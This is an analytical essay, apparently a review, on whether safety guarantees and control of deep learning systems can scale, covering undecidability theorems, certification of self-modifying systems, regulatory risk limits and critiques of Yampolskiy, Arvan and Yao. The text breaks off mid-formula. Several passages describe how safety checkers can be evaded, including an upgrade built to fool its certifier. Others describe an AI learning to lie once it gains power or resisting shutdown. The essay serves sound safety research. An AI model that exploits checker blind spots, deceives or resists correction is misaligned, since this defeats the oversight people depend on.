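# Can guarantees of control over deep learning systems keep up with their capability, and does scaling alone produce general capability?

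## What a guarantee of control over a deep learning system would say

Deep learning builds software by having a computer adjust millions or billions of numbers until a program does well on examples, instead of having a programmer write out the steps. Chatbots, image recognisers and much self-driving software use it. These systems have become far more capable, completing harder and more varied tasks, but nobody can yet prove much about how the largest will behave. Some researchers argue that present methods will never yield strong guarantees for much more capable systems, while others think better techniques could. The disagreement matters more if scaling alone (more computation, more data, larger models) can produce a system competent at most of the cognitive work that people do. It is hard to judge whether a guarantee is possible before settling what kind of claim it is, which depends on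 how these systems are made.

### How training produces a network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed operation to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Once engineers have chosen this layout, the weights alone determine what the network computes. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are meaningless.

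Training requires a measure of error, which engineers call the loss. A language model, for instance, assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Its loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did come next: about 0.7 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which states for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. In gradient descent the computer moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

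new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

It repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

A network that predicts text well is not yet a useful assistant, so developers usually add reinforcement learning. The network produces answers, a scoring process gives each a reward, and the computer adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The rewards may come from people, from another network trained to imitate people's ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A panel of 24 researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), noted that developers collect such feedback from thousands of people and that the expense has become a bottleneck.

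No one writes down the resulting behaviour. Engineers write code for the network's layout, loss and update rule, and much the same code would work whether the training examples were legal contracts or chess games. An inspector can point to the line in an ordinary thermostat program that cuts the heating at 25 degrees, but a network has no such line. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a program that plays noughts and crosses as the easy case, because people can verify it in its source code. The AAAI panel says the field increasingly studies emergent behaviour rather than the designed and validated properties it once studied.

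Every weight in a network is stored in a file, and the function the network computes is exactly defined, but engineers lack a short description of what that function does. A low loss does not provide one, because it measures performance only on the examples used to compute it. It does not by itself show what happens under distribution shift, when a system meets situations that differ from those it was trained or tested on.

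### The five parts of a guarantee

Suppose a carmaker promises that its self-driving car will stop when a passenger asks. Nobody could refute this promise as stated, because the carmaker could excuse almost any failure by saying that the road was icy, the software was an older version, or the car did stop eventually. The promise becomes testable when the carmaker specifies five things: the system (this network, with these weights, and the sensors and brakes around it), the range of situations (say, paved roads in daylight and a clearly spoken command), the property (the car stands still, out of traffic, within sixty seconds), the permitted probability of failure (one command in a million), and who can check the claim (a regulator with access to the weights and the test data).

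Leaving out any one of these undermines the others. If engineers retrain the network, its weights change and the old guarantee covers a system no longer in use. No behaviour can violate a vague property, so the guarantee needs a specification, a precise statement of what behaviour is acceptable. Without a certificate, a proof or calculation that a third party can check, outsiders have to take the maker's word.

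Disputes over whether guarantees are possible often depend on parts of the guarantee that the disputants leave unstated. Yampolskiy concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI. He is considering a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and he sets the permitted failure probability at zero. An engineer can prove something about a small network over a bounded set of inputs without contradicting him, and his argument does not show that such a proof is worthless.

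### Proofs, bounds and test records

Guarantees that include all five parts can still differ greatly in strength. The strongest is a proof that the system's behavior is acceptable in every situation in the stated range. Computer scientists already have such proofs for some hardware and software. The AAAI panel credits automated reasoning programs with verifying both, and contrasts their sound deductions with the reasoning of language models, which it calls merely plausible.

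A weaker claim bounds the probability of failure by stating that f(x) is unacceptable with probability at most p when situations arise according to some distribution. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses a similar quantity, the "alignment error", which is the share of inputs on which a system acts unsafely. Even an error of zero does not prove that every input is safe, because an infinite range may include unsafe inputs whose total probability is zero. This difference matters when an attacker searches for those inputs instead of drawing situations at random. A bound that holds for ordinary users may give little protection against a person who tries a million odd phrasings and keeps the one that works.

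A record of passed tests is the weakest of all, since it establishes only that f(x) was acceptable for the particular x that somebody tried. Yao points out that for any finite set of tests there exists a system that passes them all and fails catastrophically on some other input. This is correct, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a system. Deriving a bound from a test record requires a further argument that the tests represent the range of inputs. Without that argument, the record may be good evidence, but it is not a guarantee.

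### Control of actions and alignment of aims

A guarantee of control could promise different kinds of property. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" and uses the example to distinguish four kinds of control. Under explicit control, the car halts at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, the software infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car stops at a gym without any order, because the software has calculated that a workout would do the passenger good.

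Explicit control is the easiest to specify, since a stopwatch and a speedometer are enough to check it, but it may get the passenger killed. Implicit control needs a definition of a safe place. Aligned control needs a standard for what the passenger really wanted, which no instrument measures. More desirable behaviour is therefore harder to specify. Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct and stop a system and have it comply. Under delegated control, there is no command to comply with, so controllability remains only if the passenger can still overrule the destination.

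The distinction between what a system can do and what it aims at cuts across these types. A system's aims here are the outcomes its behaviour tends towards. Yampolskiy calls the two approaches capability control and motivational control. Capability control limits the harm a system could cause whatever its aims, through a restricted environment, a shut-off mechanism or a tripwire. Motivational control tries to give the system harmless aims to begin with. Either can succeed without the other. A system with bad aims may do no damage inside a secure enclosure, and one with excellent aims may resist a shutdown that would interrupt its work.

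A guarantee about a system's actions has the advantage that it can be stated in terms of events an outsider can observe, whereas a claim about the system's aims covers what it would do in circumstances that may never have arisen. Yampolskiy nonetheless reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure for superintelligence. This does not show that enclosures fail for weaker systems. He also observes that people who remain in control can give malicious orders, so even a perfect guarantee of obedience would not guarantee safety.

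### How the tolerated probability shrinks

A failure rate that is acceptable in a film recommender would be intolerable in a system that runs a power grid. Yao models this with a tool from risk engineering, the F-N curve, which relates the frequency F of an accident to the number N of people it kills. The usual limit has the form F × Nᵅ ≤ k, where k is a constant and the exponent α is at least 1. Yao puts potential damage D in place of deaths and assumes that D rises with capability. The tolerated probability of catastrophe is then

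p = k / Dᵅ

or, in other words, p is proportional to D to the power of minus α.

Suppose society tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a system does $10 million of damage, and that the system's successor could do $100 million. With α = 1, the tolerated probability falls to 1 in 100,000, and the expected loss stays at $1,000 a year. With α = 2, the tolerated probability falls to 1 in a million. An exponent above 1 therefore means that society is especially averse to large accidents.

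Yao infers that the tolerated error p approaches zero as capability grows without limit, but this holds only if the possible damage D also grows without limit. If the worst outcome would do finite damage, p levels off at a very small positive number. Yampolskiy takes the stricter view that partial safety does not exist where human existence is at stake, which amounts to making D infinite in Yao's formula. The tolerated error would then be exactly zero, which rules out every statistical guarantee in advance. D also probably does not depend on capability alone. A very capable model with no outside connections may be able to do less damage than a mediocre one with access to the power grid, so capability control can work by reducing D, which raises the failure probability that people can accept.

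Regulators of older technologies have had to quantify this trade-off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sorts failures by severity in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used numerical benchmarks for reactors. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 NRC history, describes their origins.

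| Event | Highest tolerated frequency (order of magnitude) | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failure: slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | FAA |
| Major failure: distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | FAA |
| Hazardous failure: a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million flight hours | FAA |
| Catastrophic failure: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | FAA |
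| Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | NRC |
| Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1 million reactor-years | NRC |

The pattern agrees with Yao's model in direction, but the aviation categories are verbal and don't give a value of α. Nuclear regulation comes closer to giving one. In 1980, according to the NRC history, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards proposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If we treat that coefficient as α, the tolerated frequency of an accident with ten times the deaths would be about one-sixteenth as high.

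The aviation and nuclear limits use different units. The aviation limit of one failure per billion hours applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from a target of one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems, divided among roughly 100 failure conditions. The nuclear limit of one large release per million reactor-years is about one per 9 billion hours, which is some nine times stricter than the limit for a single aircraft failure condition and nearly 900 times stricter than the target for the whole aircraft. Yao shows how much the unit matters for AI. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second, with a catastrophic error in one decision per billion, would fail about every 11.6 days. To match the aviation limit, it could make only about one such error in 3.6 million billion decisions.

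Neither regulator relies on the number alone. The FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, and it requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. Engineers reach figures like one in a billion mostly by designing systems that fail only when several independent faults coincide. Three such faults, each with a probability of one in a thousand, have a one in a billion chance of occurring together. Copies of one neural network don't provide this protection because they all make the same mistake on the same input.

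The nuclear figures are even looser. In 1990 the commission called the core-damage figure a useful benchmark but declined to make its numerical objectives licensing requirements, because the estimates were too uncertain. According to the NRC history, the commission's staff also tried to define "large release" and gave up in 1993, so the strictest number in the table applies to an event the agency never defined. The underlying 1986 policy statement was still unchanged in August 2025, although an executive order had by then directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale. In July 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing.

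### What it means for a guarantee to scale

A guarantee scales if certifying it stays affordable as systems become more capable and the tolerated probability of failure shrinks. Certification costs rise with capability because more capable systems are usually larger or more complicated, which makes each check more expensive, and because the lower tolerance demands more checking. The FAA expects more extensive analysis for more complex systems and more severe failures, so some growth in cost is normal. Even a large increase can be affordable, since a certificate that costs a hundred times as much may be worth buying for a system that earns a thousand times as much.

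The key factor is how steeply the work of certification grows as the tolerance p shrinks. If possible damage rises a thousandfold and α = 1, the tolerance falls from one in a million to one in a billion. With a technique whose work is proportional to 1/p, certification then takes a thousand times as much work, before counting any increase due to the larger system. If the work grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, it rises by half.

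Yao expects the steep case and illustrates it with two crossing curves. As capability grows, the tolerated error falls exponentially and the effort needed for verification rises exponentially. The curves are schematic and aren't plotted from measurements. The falling curve is based on the assumptions about damage and tolerance, and the rising curve is based on theorems about the worst case. Yao also gives rough figures for the gap. Verification is feasible for error rates above about one in a hundred, while practical safety requires rates below one in a million. Yao offers these figures as examples and does not derive them from any particular system.

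## Proofs that no procedure can check every program for safety

Yao's curves describe checks that come to need too much computing power, while some older theorems describe checks that no amount of computing power can complete. These theorems come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot compute. They are relevant to AI because a neural network and the code that runs it together form a program. Some researchers conclude from them that nobody will ever be able to guarantee that a highly capable system is safe.

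### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts down from ten to zero finishes, while one that searches for an odd number divisible by two runs forever. The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and any input and reports correctly, within a finite time, whether the program finishes on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

The standard proof starts by assuming that a procedure H solves the problem. A programmer can then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would finish with its own code as input. If H's answer is "finishes", G enters an endless loop. If H's answer is "runs forever", G stops. When G runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer. That contradicts the assumption that H solves the problem, so H cannot exist.

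If a program stops, we can find that out by running it. But a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day, so no amount of waiting can show that it will run forever.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to any property that depends only on a program's input-output behaviour, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For each such property, no procedure can correctly determine whether every program has it. Computer scientists call a question of this kind undecidable. For example, it is undecidable whether a login program accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the code is under a thousand lines long, which a procedure can check by counting the lines.

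### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to dangerous machines. Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program P, a programmer could then write a program Q that runs P in isolation, so that P can't affect anything outside, and performs a fixed harmful act if P finishes. Q does harm exactly when P halts, so the checker's answer about Q would settle whether P halts. Since this would work for every P, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

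Alfonseca and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that harm can be perfectly defined in a precise programming language, so their proof does not depend on the concept being vague.

To extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence, they assume that the superintelligent machine can simulate any program, that its inputs include every input such programs could take, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people in a finite time. They count a control strategy as containment only if it stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act when there is not, so a strategy that blocked everything would not count. With these assumptions and definitions, they conclude that no single algorithm solves the containment problem in every instance.

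They add that in practice people would have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". This is a large concession because it leaves room for every guarantee that permits a stated probability of failure. The Max Planck Society announced the result under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond the theorem.

### Yampolskiy's case against control

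Yampolskiy treats undecidability as one part of a broader thesis that people can't fully control advanced AI. He also argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before spending resources on it, and that nobody has shown the control problem is solvable even in principle. This is a fair objection to confidence that control is possible, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms and saying "I can't see any way to do that," and says he is aiming for a proof.

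In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He argues that developers would have to write the most complex software ever without bugs on the first attempt, then keep it bug-free for a hundred years or more. The essay *designing for perpetual control* quotes him as saying that the software keeps "rewriting code indefinitely".

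In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break this argument into premises. One premise, which Yampolskiy left unstated, is that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Another is that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, where a proof about the system would not cover them. The paper also compares his reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the risks manageable. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

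The comparison with perpetual motion assumes much of what it should prove. The laws of thermodynamics rule out every perpetual motion machine, but no theorem similarly rules out safe programs. For example, a program that prints one line and stops will be just as safe in a hundred years. The analogy is stronger for software that keeps changing, but then the argument depends on those changes.

The survey Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sorts theorems by the mechanism that produces the limit.

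| Mechanism | Source of the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Proofs and procedures cannot reach every truth | Rice's theorem |
| Induction | Finite experience fits many different models | "No free lunch" theorems: over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well on average |
| Indistinguishability | Different inner states produce the same data | Unobservability in control theory |
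| Trade-offs | Several goals cannot all reach their best values at once | Arrow's theorem on voting |
| Intractability | Solutions need too much time or memory | Building machine ethics from the bottom up |

The survey also grades how well each result is established. It counts Rice's theorem and the uncontainability result of Alfonseca and colleagues as proven. It grades Yampolskiy's own uncontrollability result lower, as proven but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions". Haider retells one argument of this type in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, in which a machine can neither obey nor disobey the order "Disobey this order". The contradiction is real, but operators lose little if the machine reports that the order makes no sense. Brcic and Yampolskiy accordingly conclude only that the deductive results rule out guarantees of 100%.

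### Programs that no rulebook can certify

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) determines which side of a safety question is undecidable. In its setting, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. The theorems assume that the programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. They also assume that the rules concern only visible behaviour and that every verdict needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. The gatekeeper may search for certificates for any length of time. Theorem 1 covers the first three rows below, and Theorem 3 covers the last.

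| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, for the first T steps only | Yes, by running the program for T steps | Yes, by running the program for T steps |

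A gatekeeper can prove that a program is unsafe by watching it perform the forbidden operation, but a program that has not performed it so far might do so at the next step. Confidentiality is harder to check because even a leak can be impossible to confirm. If one run has published a number and the other has not, the other may just be slower and publish the same number later.

Theorem 2 shows that, in general, certificates can cover a class of programs exactly when some procedure can list a set of finite records of behaviour such that the class consists of all programs whose behaviour begins with one of them. This condition holds for "has opened the safe" but not for "will never open the safe".

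Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program cannot certify this one, so the search never ends and the program never performs the operation. Its code is only slightly longer than the rulebook's. Another example searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

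A time limit of T steps makes every question decidable, but by Theorem 3 it does not make checking fast. For any checker that is always right, there is a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the checker finished before the limit, its verdict would be wrong, so it must spend roughly T steps on this program, assuming that programs can simulate one another efficiently. The program's length grows only with the logarithm of T, so a limit of a billion steps adds about 30 bits.

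These are worst cases, and Pérez-Acle measured how rare they are among programs not designed to defeat a checker. Of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but a 128-step test missed none. Random programs are a poor model of either trained networks or attackers, so the result does not give a failure rate for AI, but it does show that the difficulty comes from programs built to exploit the checker and not from ordinary complexity.

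### Certifying a system that rewrites itself

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) covers both fixed and self-modifying systems. Its central theorem for fixed systems is that no universal procedure can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably. For unlimited inputs, this follows from Rice's theorem. To address the objection that real hardware is finite, Gumbau Mezquita uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which shows that no procedure can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. He grants, however, that exhaustive search can settle whether one particular finite structure is safe.

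Theorem 7 concerns change. It imagines a computable rule that turns each program into its successor, and it makes these assumptions:

- Some programs count as safe and others do not, and a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe.
- A successor's behaviour depends only on what the present program does and not on how its code is written.
- The rule leaves the silent program unsafe and makes at least one safe program unsafe.

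Under these assumptions, no procedure can decide for every program whether a fixed modification leaves the program's safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "status unchanged". Counting a program that gives no output as unsafe makes sense if the safety rule requires an answer, but not if it only forbids harm, since a program that does nothing harms nobody. The proof could still be adapted to a rule that only forbids harm, because it needs only one program whose status changes and one whose status stays the same.

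Gumbau Mezquita's inference from the theorem is more doubtful. He concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system's successor will be safe, even when people know the present system is safe. His own example contradicts this. There, "safe" means giving an output for every input, and the rule produces a successor that gives no output for any input except zero. Anyone who knows that the present program is safe therefore knows that its successor will be unsafe. The undecidable question in the example is whether the present program is safe.

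His conclusion does hold for some other rules. If each successor first runs an arbitrary program chosen by its predecessor and answers only after that program finishes, then predicting whether the successor is safe requires solving the halting problem. The result therefore depends on how a system may modify itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem can be avoided by permitting only a small, fixed set of modifications, though this somewhat limits self-improvement.

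### From every program to one program

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but a guarantee in the five-part sense covers one particular system. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to Alfonseca and colleagues. They note that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have likewise proved that a particular operating system correctly implements its design. A designer who develops a program and its proof together doesn't need a method that works on other programs.

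Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change cannot be so restricted. No theorem supports this judgement about usefulness. CSER answers that an AI could surpass people at all their routine tasks without running arbitrary subroutines.

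A machine that can simulate any program can still be provably harmless if no simulation's result can trigger a harmful act. The impossibility proof assumes that P is harmless while Q simulates it, because P runs in isolation. Q is hard to check only because its designer made its harmful act depend on whether P halts. A real system that acts on what it computes may contain many such dependencies, but designers can limit them.

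A checker can also avoid this limit by refusing some safe programs. By Pérez-Acle's Theorem 4, a checker that always reaches a verdict can admit every obligatory program and no forbidden ones exactly when some decidable set contains all the obligatory programs and none of the forbidden ones. That set need not contain every safe program. Some software already works this way. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs that extend an operating system's kernel, admits only those it can prove safe. Proof-carrying code requires each program to come with a checkable proof of safety.

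A checker that never admits an unsafe program must also refuse some safe ones, which makes it less useful. In Pérez-Acle's experiments on every possible machine with three to five states, the crudest rule, which refuses any machine that contains the forbidden operation, admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. More careful methods refuse less. On short programs, safe and unsafe together, they reached a verdict about safety in 98.2% of cases, abstained on the rest and never made a mistake. These figures don't measure how much a checker would refuse from a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time.

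A single pass through a fixed neural network avoids undecidability. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that a network with a finite number of layers performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input has L bits, a computer could in principle test all 2ᴸ possible inputs, although even 300 bits give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Melo and colleagues also propose a filter in which a judging function examines each output, and the system replaces any output that fails with one already known to pass. The guarantee then holds whatever the network has learned, but it is only as good as the judging function, which they consider the main difficulty.

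### Loops, tools and self-modification

The most capable systems now make many passes. A language model generates text piece by piece, taking the text so far as input each time, until it produces an end marker. If no marker appears, developers stop it after a fixed number of steps. An agent adds another loop, in which the model's output runs a tool and the tool's result becomes new input. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that such loops can bring undecidability back, because the whole process may never end even though each pass does. The filter may also fail to protect anyone, since checking each output separately doesn't establish that the outputs are safe together.

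Memory matters for the same reason. Turing observed that a person with paper, pencil and eraser can in effect carry out any program. A fixed network that can keep extending a file may, in principle, be able to do the same.

Melo and colleagues therefore propose a built-in limit that forces every system to reach a final state. They suggest that a checker should face around 2⁸⁰ possibilities rather than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states of a one-megabit memory. Even 2⁸⁰ cases would take a million computers, each checking a billion cases a second, about 38 years. No shortcut works in every case, because Pérez-Acle's results show that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits itself and, on some of them, about 2ᵐ steps. A limit on running time makes an otherwise impossible check possible, but the check still takes a great deal of computation unless the system's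 design is much more tightly restricted.

A system that modifies itself raises a different problem, because its certificate applies to code that no longer exists. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) constructs a candidate upgrade that is good if the certifier rejects it and bad if the certifier accepts it, which it calls the formal counterpart of hacking an evaluator. The same construction defeats a program that only has to find one improvement among many proposals. Such an upgrade must in effect be able to run the certifier, so keeping the certifier secret might help in practice, unless the system can work out what the certifier does.

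Another obstacle is Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. Haider imagines an AI that acts only when it can prove the consequences good and that must design a more powerful successor. The AI can't prove in general that whatever the successor proves will be true. This rules out blanket trust in the successor's reasoning, but not proofs about particular actions. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats Löb's and Rice's theorems as limiting self-improvement without ruling it out, and accepts approximate trust over a bounded period.

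If proof is unavailable, a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system makes to itself might still suffice, even if it makes occasional mistakes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two requirements for a long series of changes. The probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total, while the probabilities of accepting a good change must add up to infinity, so that improvement continues. A gate that wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes fails the first requirement. If its errors were independent, it would have about a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 unsafe changes. If its probability of error on the nth change were instead 1/(100n²), the total risk would stay below 2% however many changes were proposed. The gate would have to keep getting stricter without rejecting nearly everything, which is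 possible only under certain conditions.

Designers can also restrict what a system may change about itself. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes software whose self-improvement loop can tighten its own constraints but not loosen them. A machine exhaustively checked a bounded model of the software and found no action that could bypass the safety controls. This core property held through six later releases. The proof concerns the model, so its value for the running software depends on how closely the two match. Still, it shows that self-modification does not by itself make every guarantee impossible.

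### What the theorems rule out

The theorems rule out a checker that always decides correctly whether a program is safe, if the programs can be of any kind and run for any length of time. More computing power or a cleverer algorithm would not make such a checker possible. This is a serious practical limit for a company that wants to let an AI system write and run arbitrary code after a quick automatic inspection. An inspection that is fast on every program must sometimes abstain or be wrong, and an AI system that understands how the inspection works could look for those cases.

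People who write safety rules can adapt to part of this. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a visible event can satisfy once and for all, such as publishing a signed attestation before acting. Engineers can enforce "never" by intercepting the forbidden operation when a program attempts it, so they do not have to predict whether it will. The software must be able to recognise the operation, as it easily can with a command that opens a valve. Blocking "harm" would require the perfect definition of harm that Alfonseca and colleagues assumed only for the sake of argument.

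None of these results settles whether a particular trained network is safe or whether anyone can prove that it is. The argument that programs can be designed to be provable is strongest when engineers choose the program's structure with the proof in mind. In deep learning, engineers choose the architecture and the training method, but gradient descent sets the weights.

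## Whether finite training can fix how a network behaves in new situations

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights according to their performance on a finite set of examples. A network that takes ten yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer has 1,024 possible inputs. If it answers 1,000 of them correctly in training, 24 remain, and 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) different rules agree with every example. Exactly half of those rules answer yes on any given remaining input, so the examples alone give no information about the answers to the remaining inputs.

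Philosophers call this underdetermination: the evidence fits several theories that disagree about cases nobody has observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* finds one form of it in Descartes, who noted that an all-powerful demon could give him the same experiences as a real world would. Nelson Goodman's 1955 "new riddle of induction" is closer to the problem with networks. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

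### Arvan's argument about language models

The philosopher Marcus Arvan applies the riddle to AI in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a 2025 Scientific American essay based on his paper in *AI & Society*. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything the model did before that date would fit both rules. Since infinitely many such rules fit any body of evidence, Arvan concludes that no test can show which one a model has learned. He says the same of research on a network's inner workings, which also yields only finitely many observations. In the journal paper, he also concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because there are so many more misaligned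 rules.

Arvan is right that no finite set of tests can give certainty, but his conclusion about probability doesn't follow. Infinitely many separate rules can't all be equally probable, because their probabilities must add up to one. Suppose we initially assign a probability of one half to a model never lying, one quarter to it starting on day one, one eighth to it starting on day two, and so on. After ten honest days, the probability that it will never lie is about 99.9%, although infinitely many rules under which it lies later still fit the evidence.

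That figure depends on the starting probabilities, and it rises only because each day rules out a possibility. If the trigger is real power over humanity, ten days of honest behavior without that power don't rule out any possibilities. This is the strongest part of Arvan's case. Researchers can have a model control a simulated power grid, but they have to assume it would behave the same way with a real one.

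Arvan's own remedy is to use police, military and social incentives, as societies do with people. But the evidence doesn't establish that incentives will keep working, so he too has to infer future behaviour from past behaviour.

### Yao's paradox and his theorems

Yao opens *The Alignment Trap* with what he calls the Enumeration Paradox. Engineers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule that complicated behaviour should follow. He argues that to teach a network to be safe, they need examples comprehensive enough to show where each rule does and doesn't apply, and that producing those examples would require the list of rules they couldn't write.

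The paradox rests on a confusion between listing rules and recognising cases. People who can't define a cat can still label photographs of cats, and a network trained on their labels can classify photographs that nobody labelled. The dispute is over whether the examples must be comprehensive. The paradox is stronger for situations that nobody has thought of or that nobody can judge, because people can't label those.

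Yao then offers several mathematical results in support, separate from his claim about how hard verification is. A policy here is a rule that assigns an output to each input.

| Claim | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Safe policies occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights | The units replace negative sums with zero; the safety margin varies continuously with the weights, and its gradient is almost never zero |
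| Training never reaches a safe policy | The safe set has at least one dimension too few for a path to hit it by chance; starting weights are random; training paths avoid such thin sets |
| With m input bits, one function in 2 to the power 2ᵐ is safe | Exactly one function counts as safe |
| Learning about a disaster of probability p takes more than 1/p samples | The samples are independent and come from the real world |
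| Safety rules contain more information than a network can store | Most of the rules are arbitrary and unrelated to one another |
| Steps that raise capability generally lower safety | Capability depends on broad patterns, and safety on sharp exceptions to them |

A set has "measure zero" if it has zero volume. A line drawn on a sheet of paper, for example, has no area, so a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting it. Yao argues that safe policies form such a set because an arbitrarily small change to a safe network's weights can push its safety margin below the required minimum. This contradicts his assumption that the margin varies continuously. Under that assumption, a network with twice the minimum margin stays above the minimum after any sufficiently small change, so it is surrounded by a region of safe networks with positive volume.

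In Yao's own simulation, some random policies were also safe: 186 of 50,000 linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. This is a looser standard than perfect safety, but he claims the safe set has zero volume at every tolerance above zero. That cannot be true, because every policy meets a tolerance of 100%.

Even if perfectly safe policies had zero volume, training could still come very close to them. The lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss such as x² + y² also has zero volume, but with a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent removes a fifth of the remaining distance to it. After 100 steps, about two ten-billionths of the original distance is left. Gradient descent never reaches that point exactly, but getting close is enough for a guarantee that tolerates some failures, provided that a small change in the weights makes only a small change in the error.

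The bowl also shows why we can't assume that training paths avoid thin sets. A path chosen independently of a thin set will almost certainly miss it, but gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, which can lead to such a set. Whether the slope leads towards safety depends on how well the loss measures safety.

The other counts and limits depend just as heavily on their assumptions. With four input bits, one function in 65,536 is safe under Yao's formula, but if the specification forbids one answer on only one of the 16 inputs, half of all functions are safe. For a one-in-a-million disaster, about three million random samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Engineers can avoid that much sampling by simulating the disaster, as airlines do with engine failures, although they can simulate only the disasters they have imagined. Yao doesn't estimate the size of the rulebook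 or how much a network can store.

His last claim concerns the gradients of capability and safety. A small step of size s along the capability gradient changes safety by roughly

s × (capability gradient · safety gradient)

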